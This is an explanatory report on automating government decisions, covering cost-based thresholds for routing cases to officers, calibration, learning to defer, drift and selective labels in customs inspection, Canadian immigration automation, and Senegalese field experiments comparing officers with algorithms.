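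The rule can favour automation even when the machine is often wrong. In a fourth group, the machine might be wrong in 20 per cent of cases and officers in 19 per cent. The officer's extra accuracy is worth only 6, so the agency should automate the group, because a difficult case justifies a review only if the officer is better at it. But an agency that found such a group should also ask why both the machine and its officers make so many errors. The form may not collect a fact that the decision depends on. To apply the rule, an agency also needs to know its officers' error rate, which few agencies have measured.

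### When is a score of 95 per cent really 95 per cent?

The cost rule needs true error rates, but a model supplies scores. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcomes occur. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calibrated model for which about 80 per cent of the cases scored at 0.8 turn out to be positive. Similarly, a model that reports 95 per cent certainty should be right about 95 per cent of the time. If it is right only 90 per cent of the time, the expected error cost is 60 per case at that score, twice the price of a review, and the agency is automating cases that it should send to officers.

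Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gives every applicant the overall approval rate is calibrated but cannot separate likely approvals from likely refusals. When Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 types of model in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, a dummy model that always predicted the average had the best average rank on one calibration measure.

A milder version of the problem is harder to spot. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of the cases it scores at 95, but this average combines one half where it is right 99 per cent of the time and another where it is right 91 per cent of the time. With an infallible officer, the second half should go to review, because their expected error cost is 54. For this reason, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases.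 An agency that checks its scores only across all applicants could miss that they are badly wrong for a particular nationality or type of claim.

Data scientists often correct a model's scores after training. They set aside some cases with known outcomes and fit a curve that predicts the outcomes from the scores. Berta and colleagues tested dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth curves did better than methods that sort scores into bins. But a correction can make predictions worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug measured predictions with a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes, and found that Platt scaling, a widely used method, improved them in only 49.8 per cent of tests. Another method, beta calibration, helped in 67.1 per cent. Some of the strongest models seldom benefited from any correction. An agency should therefore test a correction on its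 own cases before using it.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of outcome. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the threshold is 80 per cent, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88 or 96. Errors near the threshold therefore matter most, so an agency could add extra cases from just above it to its quality sample. These checks cover only familiar kinds of case, and a model can assign high probabilities to wrong answers on others.

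### Coverage and officers' time

Coverage is the share of cases that the software settles, or 100 per cent minus the exception rate. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and prevents errors, but with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which builds on Chow's results, explains this by showing that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. If the next hundred cases to go to officers each have a 20 per cent chance of machine error, reviewing them removes about twenty errors, but if the chance is 1 per cent, it removes about one. In the second case, at the invented prices, the agency would spend 3,000 to avoid a loss of 600.

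Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. In practice, analysts can estimate the number of errors at each threshold by adding up the predicted chances of error for the cases the software would keep. This lets them compare thresholds before officers re-decide any cases. The estimates are reliable only to the extent that the predicted chances match how often the software is actually wrong.

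Officers may not have time for every case that merits a review. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 cases a day: 600 in group A, 300 in B and 100 in C. With an error cost of 1,800, officers should review all 400 cases in B and C, but they have time for only 250. After the cost of the review, the agency gains 186 from each case reviewed in C and only 6 from each in B. Officers should therefore review all of C and half of B, and the software has to decide the other half of B.

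Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved the general result that when one of two decision-makers can handle only a fixed share of the work, it should get the cases where its advantage is greatest. They calculate the division using a "shadow price", an extra charge for using scarce time, which rises until demand fits capacity. Here the shadow price is 6, which raises the effective price of a review from 30 to 36. One more review would also be worth 6, so hiring another officer would bring little benefit. If officers could handle only 50 cases a day, some of C would go without review and the shadow price would be 186, a strong argument for hiring.

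Wu and colleagues tested methods that learn each decision-maker's strengths as they assign cases. One test paired a human annotator with a neural network on noisy photographs. Across their datasets, assigning cases by type beat random assignment that gave each the same share of cases, though the pair did not always beat its better member working alone. In a test on bank data, assigning cases in batches of 100 brought a further modest improvement but caused some delay. All these systems received the correct answer soon after each decision, whereas a visa office may wait months to learn that a visitor has overstayed.

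### Training a model with the officer in view

The simple reject option assigns every review the same expected loss. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this fixed loss with one based on the errors that the particular decision-maker is likely to make, and called the method learning to defer. They proved that the reject option is a special case of this method, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every decision. In their example, a model is poor at recognising an unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

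The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and patients, using simulated human decision-makers. In one test, the simulated person had extra information but was unreliable about certain groups and less accurate overall than the model. Dividing the cases between the two still gave the best results, because the model learned to pass on more of the cases that the person handled well. A single threshold on the model's certainty could not do this, because it ignores who will receive the case.

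Mozannar and Sontag turned deferral into one more answer that the model can give. Alongside "grant" and "refuse", say, the model assigns a probability to "defer". In training, it minimises

−log *p*(correct answer) − *d* × log *p*(defer),

where *d* is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for knowing the answer, and the second rewards it for deferring on cases the expert gets right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result is to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

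Training both parts together also changes what the model learns. A simple model may be unable to learn two very different groups of claims at once. If officers already handle one group well, joint training can assign that group to them and fit the model to the other.

The benefit of joint training depends on the price of a review. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, on photographs labelled by ordinary people, the jointly trained system was 96.3 per cent accurate and settled 52 per cent of the images itself. An alternative that modelled the machine and the person separately was 95.1 per cent accurate but settled 79 per cent. At the invented prices above, the first system's 1.2 fewer errors per hundred images are worth 720, but its 28 extra reviews cost about 830, so the less accurate system is better value. If an error costs 1,800, the more accurate system is much better value. Neither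 system was trained with a review cost, but the method allows for one and an agency should include it.

Mozannar and Sontag also found that combining a model with an expert can be less fair than using either alone. They compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The gap between the two rates was 0.23 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. It rose to 0.45 when they combined the model and the expert using the separately trained method, and their own method did not do significantly better. An agency therefore cannot show that its system is fair by testing the software and the officers separately.

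Recent research has concentrated on the practical limits of relying on human experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the expense of having several experts judge the training cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human performance vary with the work already done and sets lower and upper limits on a person's workload.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) adjusts when a system defers to an expert as the expert's accuracy changes over a session. With a simulated expert based on a real annotator whose accuracy fell sharply partway through, the system's accuracy rose from 90.4 to 93.8 per cent. The gain was about the same when the researchers replayed that annotator's actual answers, though there were only 200 of them. On chest X-rays, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect rose from 0.792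 to 0.837, but the radiologist was simulated, with deliberately exaggerated fatigue.

Most of the gain came from knowing how experts' accuracy usually declines over a session. Results on the photographs were at most 0.36 percentage points worse when the system got no feedback on whether the expert had been right lately. This is encouraging for anyone worried about surveillance of officers, a risk Mou and colleagues raise, although someone still has to record officers' accuracy at the start to learn the pattern. Feedback matters more when an expert departs from the pattern, and a system that rarely defers gets too little of it to detect that a tired expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check whether the expert has recovered.

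Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the component choosing between person and machine must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each is better. Better training cannot achieve this if the person relies on information that the system cannot observe. For example, an officer may learn from a phone call that a missing payslip is the employer's fault. The system can learn that officers do well on claims with missing payslips, but not which of those claims a phone call would resolve.

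Asking both the machine and the officer for a probability and combining their answers by formula doesn't solve the problem either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that even if both are calibrated, any fixed formula will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. They see promise in having one catch the other's obvious errors, which is a more limited task than combining two judgements on every case.

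### Should software only ever approve?

The calculations above treat every error as equally harmful. In most agencies, a wrong refusal and a wrong approval do different harm, which is the main argument for approve-only automation.

As before, officers make no mistakes and a review costs 30. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal each cost 600, the software should approve applicants whose chance of qualifying is above 95 per cent, refuse those below 5 per cent, and send the rest to an officer. If a wrong refusal costs 3,000 instead, the software should refuse only those below 1 per cent. If the software is only allowed to approve, this lower threshold is zero.

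Giving some errors more weight than others does not alone justify that last step, because with any finite weight there are still some applicants whom it would be better to refuse automatically. But the agency would have to know that its error rate in this group was below 1 per cent. To be reasonably confident of that, it would have to re-decide about 300 refusals and find no mistakes, and re-decide more for each group of applicants it wanted to check separately.

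An officer can also act on a doubtful application, such as by asking for the missing document, so a review is more valuable for people heading for refusal than for people heading for approval. Refused applicants deserve an explanation too, while approved applicants rarely want one. Telling a refused applicant that "applications like yours usually fail" describes other people and gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute.

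When software can only approve applications, officers must spend time on hopeless ones. This takes more of their time when refusals are common, as they have become in Canada. The policy is hardest to defend where a refusal depends on one plain fact, such as an applicant being under the minimum age, because the software can give the complete reason and the applicant can easily show that the recorded age is wrong if it is.

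Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian immigration firm, observes that IRCC's written commitment not to automate refusals gives the public a standard to hold the department to. The firm also says that routing and risk indicators can influence the setting in which an officer decides. Critics of approve-only automation worry about this influence because an officer may count the lack of an automatic approval against the applicant.

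The officer would have some statistical grounds for counting the missing automatic approval against the applicant. Suppose 80 applicants in 100 qualify and the software approves 40 of those 80. Only 40 of the remaining 60 qualify, so the officer should expect to approve 67 per cent rather than 80. But the file usually already contains the facts that kept the application out of the automatic group, so an officer who weighs those facts and also counts the missing approval against the applicant is counting the same thing twice.

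IRCC says that officers still approve most of the visitor-record applications that its tool does not. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* likewise says that an officer may still approve work permit applications, including those from recent graduates, that are not approved automatically. This is somewhat reassuring, but officers might have approved even more people if they had not known about the triage. Although the department sends officers some files from its simplest tier as blind checks, officers can still infer that a file they receive is probably not an easy one. On the figures from its 2018 pilot, the checks would add only about 4 easy files to every 60 others. To answer this objection, an agency would still need to hide the existence of triage from a random group of officers and compare their approval rates with those of other officers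 on similar files.

Complaints about waiting are partly about what agencies count when they calculate the line, because a review takes applicants' time as well as the agency's money. If an agency counts the wait too, it will automate more approvals near the threshold. People who still need an officer will benefit only if the agency spends the time it saves on their files, so it should set a target for their waiting times and publish the results. Automatic refusals would also shorten the queue, but mainly by refusing some applicants sooner.

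Wrong approvals also do harm. They use up public money or limited places, and a family that receives a benefit by mistake may have to repay it after spending it. One bad rule can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a careless officer can handle only a limited number of files. These harms are a reason to set the approval threshold high, though not to let software refuse people. If a wrong approval costs 1,800, the threshold rises from 95 to about 98 per cent. For some decisions, a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal. An agency that licenses people to handle explosives, for example, should worry much more about wrong approvals, so software that can only approve would be a poor choice there.

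## How can a system notice cases unlike those it has seen?

Every threshold depends on an estimate of the software's error rate, which an agency makes from cases it has already decided. That estimate may be worthless for a novel case, but a learned model usually still returns a score, because it applies the same arithmetic to the recorded facts even if that combination never appeared in its training data.

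Suppose a decision tree has a leaf for visa applicants who have visited before, left on time and have a job at home. Officers approved 99 per cent of the 5,000 past applicants who reached it. A recruiter then starts arranging short holidays for people, planning to place them in illegal work on their second visit, and gives each of them a payslip. When they apply for the second visit, they reach the same leaf, so the model scores them at 99 per cent. That figure is accurate for the 5,000 past applicants, but none of them came through this recruiter.

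Uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different. A score near 50 per cent usually means that similar past applicants had mixed results, and the case goes to an officer. If there were no similar applicants, the score could be 50 or 99 per cent, and a threshold would send the case to an officer only if the score were near 50.

### Where new cases come from

Sometimes the applicants or the goods are new. In one African country's customs records, two countries were the main suppliers of goods with tariff codes starting with 620 (a range that covers woven clothing) in 2015, but a third took over from 2017. A model trained on the 2015 records would have had few examples of the new trade to learn from, though neither the law nor what counted as undervaluation had changed.

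A change in law or policy can change the correct outcome even when the applicants stay the same. If a government doubles the savings that a student must show, some bank statements that used to justify approval now justify refusal. This is concept drift in the strict sense, a change over time in the link between the facts of a case and its correct outcome. Customs researchers often use the term more loosely, for any change in the data.

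People also adapt to the rules. An importer who notices that officers never open small consignments from established firms can buy such a firm to avoid inspection. Plenty of adaptation is honest. For example, advisers tell clients which documents to attach, and applicants who draft their letters with a language model may end up sounding like the people officers used to approve.

An agency should handle new goods, new laws and deliberate evasion differently. New goods usually leave traces in the file, so software has some chance of detecting them. The government announces new laws in advance, so the agency doesn't need software to detect them, but someone has to tell the data scientists. Deliberate evasion is the hardest to detect, because the evader tries to make the file look ordinary.

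### What an agency never finds out

An agency usually learns the right answer in only some cases, which limits its ability to correct its model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail. A judge has the criminal history of every defendant, but only those released before trial can show whether they would reoffend. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision selects which ones anyone observes.

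A customs office has the same problem. Officers learn whether a declaration was true only if they open the container. If the software clears a smuggler's container without inspection, the office records it as an ordinary import.

Automatic approvals are particularly uninformative because IRCC's models learn from officers' decisions, and no officer has decided whether these applications meet the eligibility requirements. If IRCC records such an application simply as "approved" and adds it to the next training set, the model will learn from its own output.

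Retraining can then make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a worked example of a model with a single setting, the weight it puts on one feature of an applicant. Everyone the model accepts has the feature and turns out well. Because the records contain no evidence against a heavier weight, retraining on them pushes the weight to its maximum, regardless of how the rejected applicants would have turned out.

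Always inspecting the riskiest cases can also prevent an agency from learning what makes them risky. Suppose a customs office inspects only low-priced shipments from new importers, and finds fraud in 30 per cent of them. Ten thousand more such inspections would make that estimate more precise, but they could not show whether the price or the newness matters. Among new importers with ordinary prices, the fraud rate might be 2 per cent or 28 per cent. Inspecting a modest number of shipments outside the usual group would show which factor matters.

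*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in AI agents, where one component scores another's proposed actions and decides which to carry out. When it blocks an action, nobody sees what would have happened, so a mistaken low score may never be corrected. Randomly auditing blocked actions helps, provided the audit rate does not depend on the scores. Randomising only among the actions that pass does not help with the blocked ones. It is not yet known how large the audit must be when conditions keep changing.

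For an agency that automates approvals, the equivalent is a random sample of approved files. IRCC's blind checks on its simplest visitor-visa applications therefore not only measure errors, which gives officials grounds for confidence, but also provide officers' decisions on the one group of files that officers would otherwise not decide.

### Spending inspections on learning

The fullest experiments on this problem are several years old. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, worked with the World Customs Organization and its partners, including Nigeria's customs service. They had already built a model, DATE, which predicts whether a shipment is fraudulent and how much extra duty an inspection would raise. When they piloted it live, they found that changes in trade could ruin its performance.

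Their remedy was to use 90 per cent of inspections for the shipments DATE rated most suspicious and 10 per cent for exploration, meaning inspections chosen for what the model could learn from them. The simplest way to explore is to pick shipments at random, as many customs offices already do with a small share of imports. The researchers also designed a more elaborate method.

For each shipment, it estimates how much the model's settings would move if an inspection confirmed the model's own best guess. A confident model would barely move. The method then favours shipments that would cause large changes and that differ from one another, so that officers don't open fifty near-identical crates. It gives extra weight to shipments with high expected revenue, and to uncertain ones by the formula

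weight = 1 − 1.8 × |*p* − 0.5|,

where *p* is the predicted chance of fraud. The weight is 1 when *p* is 50 per cent and falls to 0.1, not zero, when *p* is 0 or 100 per cent. The researchers left that remainder because a model can be overconfident. In one version, the system switches to random selection when the model has recently performed badly, partly because importers who had worked out its habits could not predict a random choice.

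Testing all this required knowing what inspectors would have found in shipments that the simulated system let through. Records from three African countries, called M, N and T in the study, could provide this information because officers there had been inspecting nearly every shipment. The records covered 0.42 million, 1.93 million and 4.17 million imports respectively, of which 1.6, 4.1 and 8.2 per cent were fraudulent.

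The simulation began with a month of training data. It inspected every shipment at first, then cut the inspection rate by ten percentage points a week to 10 per cent and kept it there for years. Each week, it retrained the model on the shipments it had inspected. The main measure was the extra duty found, as a share of the most that could have been found by inspecting 10 per cent of shipments.

In country T, the fraud-only strategy ended up finding 16 per cent of the available duty, averaged over 13 weeks. Picking every shipment at random found 11 per cent, so years of data had barely helped. When a tenth of inspections were chosen at random, the same model found 57 per cent. More elaborate methods added at most another percentage point, and Kim and colleagues advise customs offices to start with a simple method.

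The fraud-only system went wrong by returning to a small group of importers even after many of their goods had become less suspicious than average. Over the whole simulation, it inspected 410,949 items from just 1,392 importers. The mixed system explored 41,100 items from 8,744 importers, and its fraud-hunting side used the results of that exploration to pick items from 7,944 importers. Among items that only this side picked, 36 per cent were fraudulent. Among those that only the fraud-only system picked, 6 per cent were, a lower rate than for the country's imports as a whole.

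One importer had made 59 declarations since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated system had inspected none of them. In August 2017, an exploratory inspection of goods the importer had declared at $478 recovered $71. That sum alone hardly justified an officer's time, but the retrained model later detected frauds by the same importer worth $774 and $2,387 in duty.

Random exploration brought a large benefit in only one of the three countries. In the other two, M and N, the fraud-only strategy scored 60 and 83 per cent, and exploration raised these scores to about 62 and 84. On a set of artificial data covering a single year, exploration reduced the score from 30 to 29 per cent. Exploration is still worthwhile for an agency that doesn't know which kind of country it is in, because it prevented a collapse in one country and did little harm elsewhere.

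The importers in these records faced near-total inspection, so they had little reason to look for gaps in the software. Real importers facing a 10 per cent rate would probably look harder. That should make random inspection more valuable than the simulation suggests, though it could also make every strategy perform worse. In practice, inspection rates are often lower still, at around 1 to 5 per cent. Country T had about 834,000 imports a year, so an office that inspected 1 per cent of them and used a tenth of those inspections to explore would make only about 16 exploratory inspections a week, across thousands of types of goods.

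### How much exploration is enough?

The best share of inspections to use for exploration varied widely. In one comparison, at week 120 of the simulation, it was 1 per cent in country M and 30 per cent in country T. An agency cannot run such a comparison on its own inspections, because it would need the results of inspections it never made. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a method called ADAPT, which adjusts the share every week.

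ADAPT first measures how far the new week's declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. It turns each declaration into a list of 16 numbers, treats each list as a point, and calculates the least total movement needed to turn one batch of points into the other. This is called the earth mover's distance. Dividing the distance by an upper limit gives a drift score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.2 corresponds to a suggested exploration rate of about 20 per cent of inspections.

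The candidate shares then range up to 25 percentage points either side of the score, in steps of five. The choice among them is made by a weighted lottery that favours shares that have recently produced a high rate of detected fraud. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must keep testing several slot machines while mostly playing the best one.

Mai and colleagues added a fourth country, C, and used a simpler fraud model with random exploration. The inspection rate was 10 per cent, except in M, where it was 2 per cent. This is the share of available duty that each approach found in the last six months:

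| Country | Fraud-only | ADAPT | Best fixed share of exploration, known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 37% | 38% (exploring with 20% of inspections) |
| T | 11% | 57% | 64% (exploring with 10%) |
| M | 97% | 89% | 97% (no exploration) |
| N | 78% | 75% | 78% (no exploration) |

ADAPT gives up some performance in some countries to protect against larger losses in others. Compared with the fraud-only strategy, it did eight percentage points worse in country M and about three worse in N, but eight better in C, and in T it found five times as much duty. Among importers new to country T, ADAPT found 13 per cent of the available duty, while the fraud-only strategy found 1 per cent.

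Removing the drift score and leaving only the lottery worsened results in all four countries, and in C they fell below those of the fraud-only strategy. Using the drift score directly, without the lottery, did about as well as the full method in C, T and N. In M it found only 74 per cent, because the score led to exploration that the country didn't need and there was no feedback on results to correct it.

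### What a detector can miss

The drift score is a fairly informative detector of unfamiliar inputs. In country T, the fraud-only strategy tended to find less duty when the score was high (a correlation of −0.55), and the link was weaker in country C (−0.23). But country N ended with a score of about 0.2, roughly the same as C, and fraud-only inspection remained the best strategy there. Traders and goods can change without changing what fraud looks like, so a high score is a reason to check more cases but doesn't prove that the model has failed.

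A low score doesn't prove that the model is still safe to rely on either. ADAPT calculates the score from the declarations alone, before officers inspect anything. If the law changes but new declarations look like the old ones, the score will hardly move, although the model may now be wrong about thousands of people. Only new decisions by officers can reveal those errors. ADAPT's second signal, the rate of detected fraud, does use new decisions, but it changes only after the model has started making mistakes.

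The score also describes a whole week's cases, but an agency has to route each case individually. The simplest check is whether officers have ever decided a case with the same importer, tariff code or type of permit. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of country T, the mixed system had, after three years, inspected goods from about 70 per cent of the importers who filed declarations the following week. Treating the remaining importers as exceptions could easily use up the inspection budget.

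More refined detectors measure how much a file differs from the past files most similar to it. Someone has to decide which differences count, and with thirty recorded facts almost everyone is unusual in some way. Such a detector will also tend to pick out people from small countries or with odd careers, because few such people have applied before. An agency that uses one should tell its officers that these applicants may deserve attention but not suspicion. The detector would miss the recruiter's clients, because their files were designed to resemble thousands of ordinary ones.

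### What the officer can see

An officer has a chance of spotting the recruiter's clients because he or she can notice details that the system has no field for, such as a typing error shared by forty payslips. The officer may also have read in the morning paper that the college named in an application has closed. Noticing these things doesn't require better judgement than the software's, only access to information the software doesn't have.

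This advantage makes it harder to learn from officers' choices later. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that selective labels are harder to handle when the decision-maker, such as a judge, observes more than the records contain. Suppose customs officers open crates that smell of fresh paint and find fraud in half of them. The records list only price, weight and origin, so a model trained on them will estimate that half of all crates with the same price, weight and origin are fraudulent, even though the unopened crates, which didn't smell of paint, may contain no fraud.

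In that situation, the paper calculates only a range for how well an algorithm could perform on certain measures of error. Calculating a single figure requires assuming that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. Random inspection makes both assumptions true by design, so it remains useful even where officers are good at choosing what to inspect. Officers can still use their hunches to direct the rest of the budget.

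The officer's advantage also depends on seeing the files. An officer who sees all forty payslips will easily notice that they share the typing error, but not if the software approves thirty-eight of the applications and sends the other two to different offices.

### A change with a date: Canadian study permits

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) accounted for a known policy change when it trained its model for study permit extensions. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), which quotes the department's impact assessment, IRCC excluded data from before 2024, citing "significant changes to the International Student Program" in December 2023 and January 2024.

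In January 2024 the government capped most study permit applications, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. IRCC's *COW* (2025), another parliamentary briefing, shows that IRCC approved 292,431 new study permits that year, 41 per cent fewer than in 2023. These figures exclude extensions, but the cap changes who will apply for an extension a year or two later, even though it doesn't in itself alter who deserves one. A model trained on the earlier years would have learned from different students under different rules.

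Leaving out the old files was sensible, but it gave the analysts fewer decisions to learn from, and this affects rare kinds of application most. A cut-off date also protects only against changes that have already happened. Post-secondary students who change schools have needed a new permit since 8 November 2024, according to *Study permits*, IRCC's instructions to officers. Before that, they only had to inform the department, as Rodrigues (2026) explains in *2025 in review*.

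Students who only wanted to change colleges would therefore hardly appear among the applications from most of 2024, before the cut-off. They were numerous a year later, when IRCC's *CIMM* briefing of October 2025 reported more extension applications than expected and said that officials were expediting those from students transferring between institutions. A model trained mainly on students who stayed at the same school could easily treat a transfer as an ordinary extension, even though the new school is what the officer is supposed to consider.

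Immigration News Canada reports that the department plans to check automatic approvals regularly against officers' decisions. These checks should eventually reveal such a problem, but how soon depends on how many transfer students are in the sample and how quickly someone retrains the model. IRCC's record on visitor visas is not entirely reassuring. The advice was to retrain every three months, but the update of the Chinese and Indian models recorded in IRCC's *Question Period Note* came nearly four years after the pilot began, well into a pandemic that had upended travel.

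A rule written by officers, like those in the visitor-visa system, would have let the department send every transfer student's application to an officer from the day the law changed, without waiting for new decisions to train the model on. It would also have lengthened a queue in which extensions already took 162 days on average, so the department would have needed to lift the rule once officers had decided enough of these cases to retrain and test the model.

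## Who decides better when officers and algorithms are tested side by side?

An officer who knows things missing from the records should decide better than software that has only the records, provided the officer can also interpret that extra information correctly. Two field experiments in Senegal's tax administration tested this and had opposite results. Officers were better than a risk score at choosing which firms to audit. But two formulas were better than officers at estimating what properties would rent for, and the formula that used no input from officers did best.

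### Choosing firms to audit

Until 2018, Senegalese tax officers chose every audit themselves. They followed no formula but tended to avoid small firms and those they had recently audited. The administration then used a risk score to select about half the audit programme in participating tax offices (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*).

The score combines two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a mismatch between a firm's tax return and other people's records, such as declared sales that are lower than the purchases its customers reported. An anomaly is a figure that is unusual for firms of similar size in the same sector, such as a very low profit rate. The researchers ranked firms within comparable groups and picked those with the highest scores. They used a simple formula instead of machine learning because they wanted officers to understand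 it and the administration had few past audit results to train a model on.

Officers proposed firms to audit without knowing which ones would be selected by score, according to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018). The registration lists 798 short audits, which one officer does from the office, and 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm and may request information for up to a year. Officers chose 166 of the full audits and 167 were selected by score, including 16 firms selected both ways. Across the programme, the firms officers chose had revenues 50 to 80 per cent larger than those selected by score.

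The latest results favour the officers. In *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report that audits selected by the algorithm's score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by officers, detected 47 per cent less evasion and were less cost-effective. The algorithm's selections did not reduce corruption either.

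In September 2025, the abstract of the same study gave the figures as 18 points and 89 per cent (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, 2025). The new abstract doesn't explain the change, but the earlier one may have reported the officers' lead as the score's shortfall. If the officers' audits find 189 francs of evasion for every 100 that the score's audits find, the officers find 89 per cent more, but the score finds only 47 per cent less. If that is what happened, the result itself hardly changed, but this is only an inference and doesn't explain the small change from 18 points to 17.

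The estimates had already changed before that. In 2022, Bachas and colleagues reported that officers were only four percentage points less likely to start audits selected by the score, and that the payments they demanded did not differ statistically between the two methods. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer still reported that both methods detected similar amounts of evasion, but that the score's selections took less time and staff to audit. No version reports that the score's selections uncovered more evasion overall, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

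The experiment also tested how officers carried out audits, as well as how firms were chosen, because officers handled both the score's cases and their own. Their pay and career incentives stayed the same, and Bachas and colleagues acknowledge that officers could put more effort into the cases they had picked. For example, if officers completed 70 of every 100 audits they chose and 53 of every 100 the score chose, the score's list would produce 24 per cent less even if the two lists were equally promising. If the 47 per cent gap counts cancelled audits as finding nothing, part of it reflects officers' reluctance rather than poor choices by the score.

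For some short audits, the researchers gave officers the score's three main warning signs, sometimes with a spreadsheet of the firm's data. This made officers more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase the evasion they found.

### Valuing property in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on the annual rent it earns or could earn. Landlords rarely report rents, so somebody has to estimate them. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared ways of doing this during the country's first digital property census. They randomly divided 96 neighbourhoods of the Dakar region into two groups, and the census went ahead in 94 of the 96.

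In half of these neighbourhoods, officers visited each property, asked the occupants about the rent if they could, and entered their own estimate. In the other half, officers recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence, and a formula used these with the property's location and size to value it. The researchers then valued the second group again with a simpler formula that used only location and size.

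Licensed property assessors valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark. The government would like to use assessors everywhere, but they charge ten times as much per day as the officers. The table shows the median tax rate each method produced for the cheapest and most expensive fifths of properties, and how far tax rates were, on average, from the median rate.

| Method | Cheapest fifth | Dearest fifth | Average deviation from the median rate |
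|---|---|---|---|
| The law, applied to the assessors' values | 4.4% | 8.6% | |
| Officers' judgement | 3.8% | 1.7% | 143% |
| Formula with officers' 18 features | 6.7% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Formula with location and size only | 5.4% | 6.6% | 46% |

Officers' judgement made a property tax fall more heavily on cheap properties, although it should fall more heavily on expensive ones. An owner's bill also depended on which officer visited. Differences between officers explained 34 per cent of the variation in the size of the errors, compared with 9 per cent under the formula that used their observations.

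The evidence suggests that officers undervalued expensive properties out of ignorance rather than because of bribery. When the researchers showed officers a photograph of an expensive property, with no owner present and nothing to gain, the average estimate was 31 per cent of its market value. Officers undervalued expensive properties to a similar degree in the census, whether or not they had met the owner. About half of the officers were tenants, and on average they paid rents in the bottom 5 per cent of the market, so many may have had little idea what expensive properties cost.

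Officers' estimates also reflected their own views about who should pay. They valued the property in the same photograph nearly a third lower when researchers told them the owner was retired. Their job was only to estimate the rent, and retired owners in the survey were no poorer than others.

Training officers with a fact sheet about property values made no difference to their results in the photograph exercise. Nor did officers improve as they valued more properties, which is unsurprising because nobody told them how far off they had been. The researchers had to drop the 77 least accurate officers, 39 per cent of the total, before the rest were statistically level with the 18-feature formula.

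When an agency automates a decision but leaves officers to enter the facts, their errors can make the decision less accurate, as the comparison of the two formulas shows. The longer formula was more accurate than the shorter one when the assessors recorded the 18 features, but less accurate in the field, because officers recorded features wrongly. The biggest problem seems to have been the type of cladding, for which officers had to choose among six options.

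Officers' judgement had some advantage for the cheapest fifth of properties. Their median valuation there was 83 per cent of market value, whereas both formulas overvalued by more than 20 per cent. Officers came closer to market value when they met the owner or the property had a tenant. The formulas still had smaller errors overall, even in this group, but officers were better at not overvaluing cheap properties. A government may reasonably care more about overvaluing these properties than about undervaluing them.

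### Why the results differ

Calling these tests "officers against algorithms" obscures which side had the expertise. The valuation formulas were trained on 4,916 estimates that licensed assessors made using their professional judgement. The officers in that comparison were temporary employees with four days' training. The formulas applied a few experts' judgement cheaply across a city. In the audit experiment, the officers were the experienced people, and there were no comparable experts whose judgement could be used to build the score.

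Data made a large difference too. The assessors had valued a representative sample of properties, so the formulas could draw on data about every kind. The audit score had outside records for only about 28 per cent of taxpayers. In the 2022 results, the score was more likely than officers to uncover evasion at firms with such records, and less likely at firms without them. This is good evidence that data matter, because the score and the tax administration were the same in both groups.

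In a similar comparison from the property experiment, the formulas became much less accurate when the researchers built them from values and rents reported in their surveys, which were less reliable than the assessors' estimates. These formulas still seemed to beat the officers, but the advantage was statistically clear only for the median error. The formulas also undertaxed expensive properties about as badly as the officers did. An agency with poor records should therefore not expect results as good as those in the table above.

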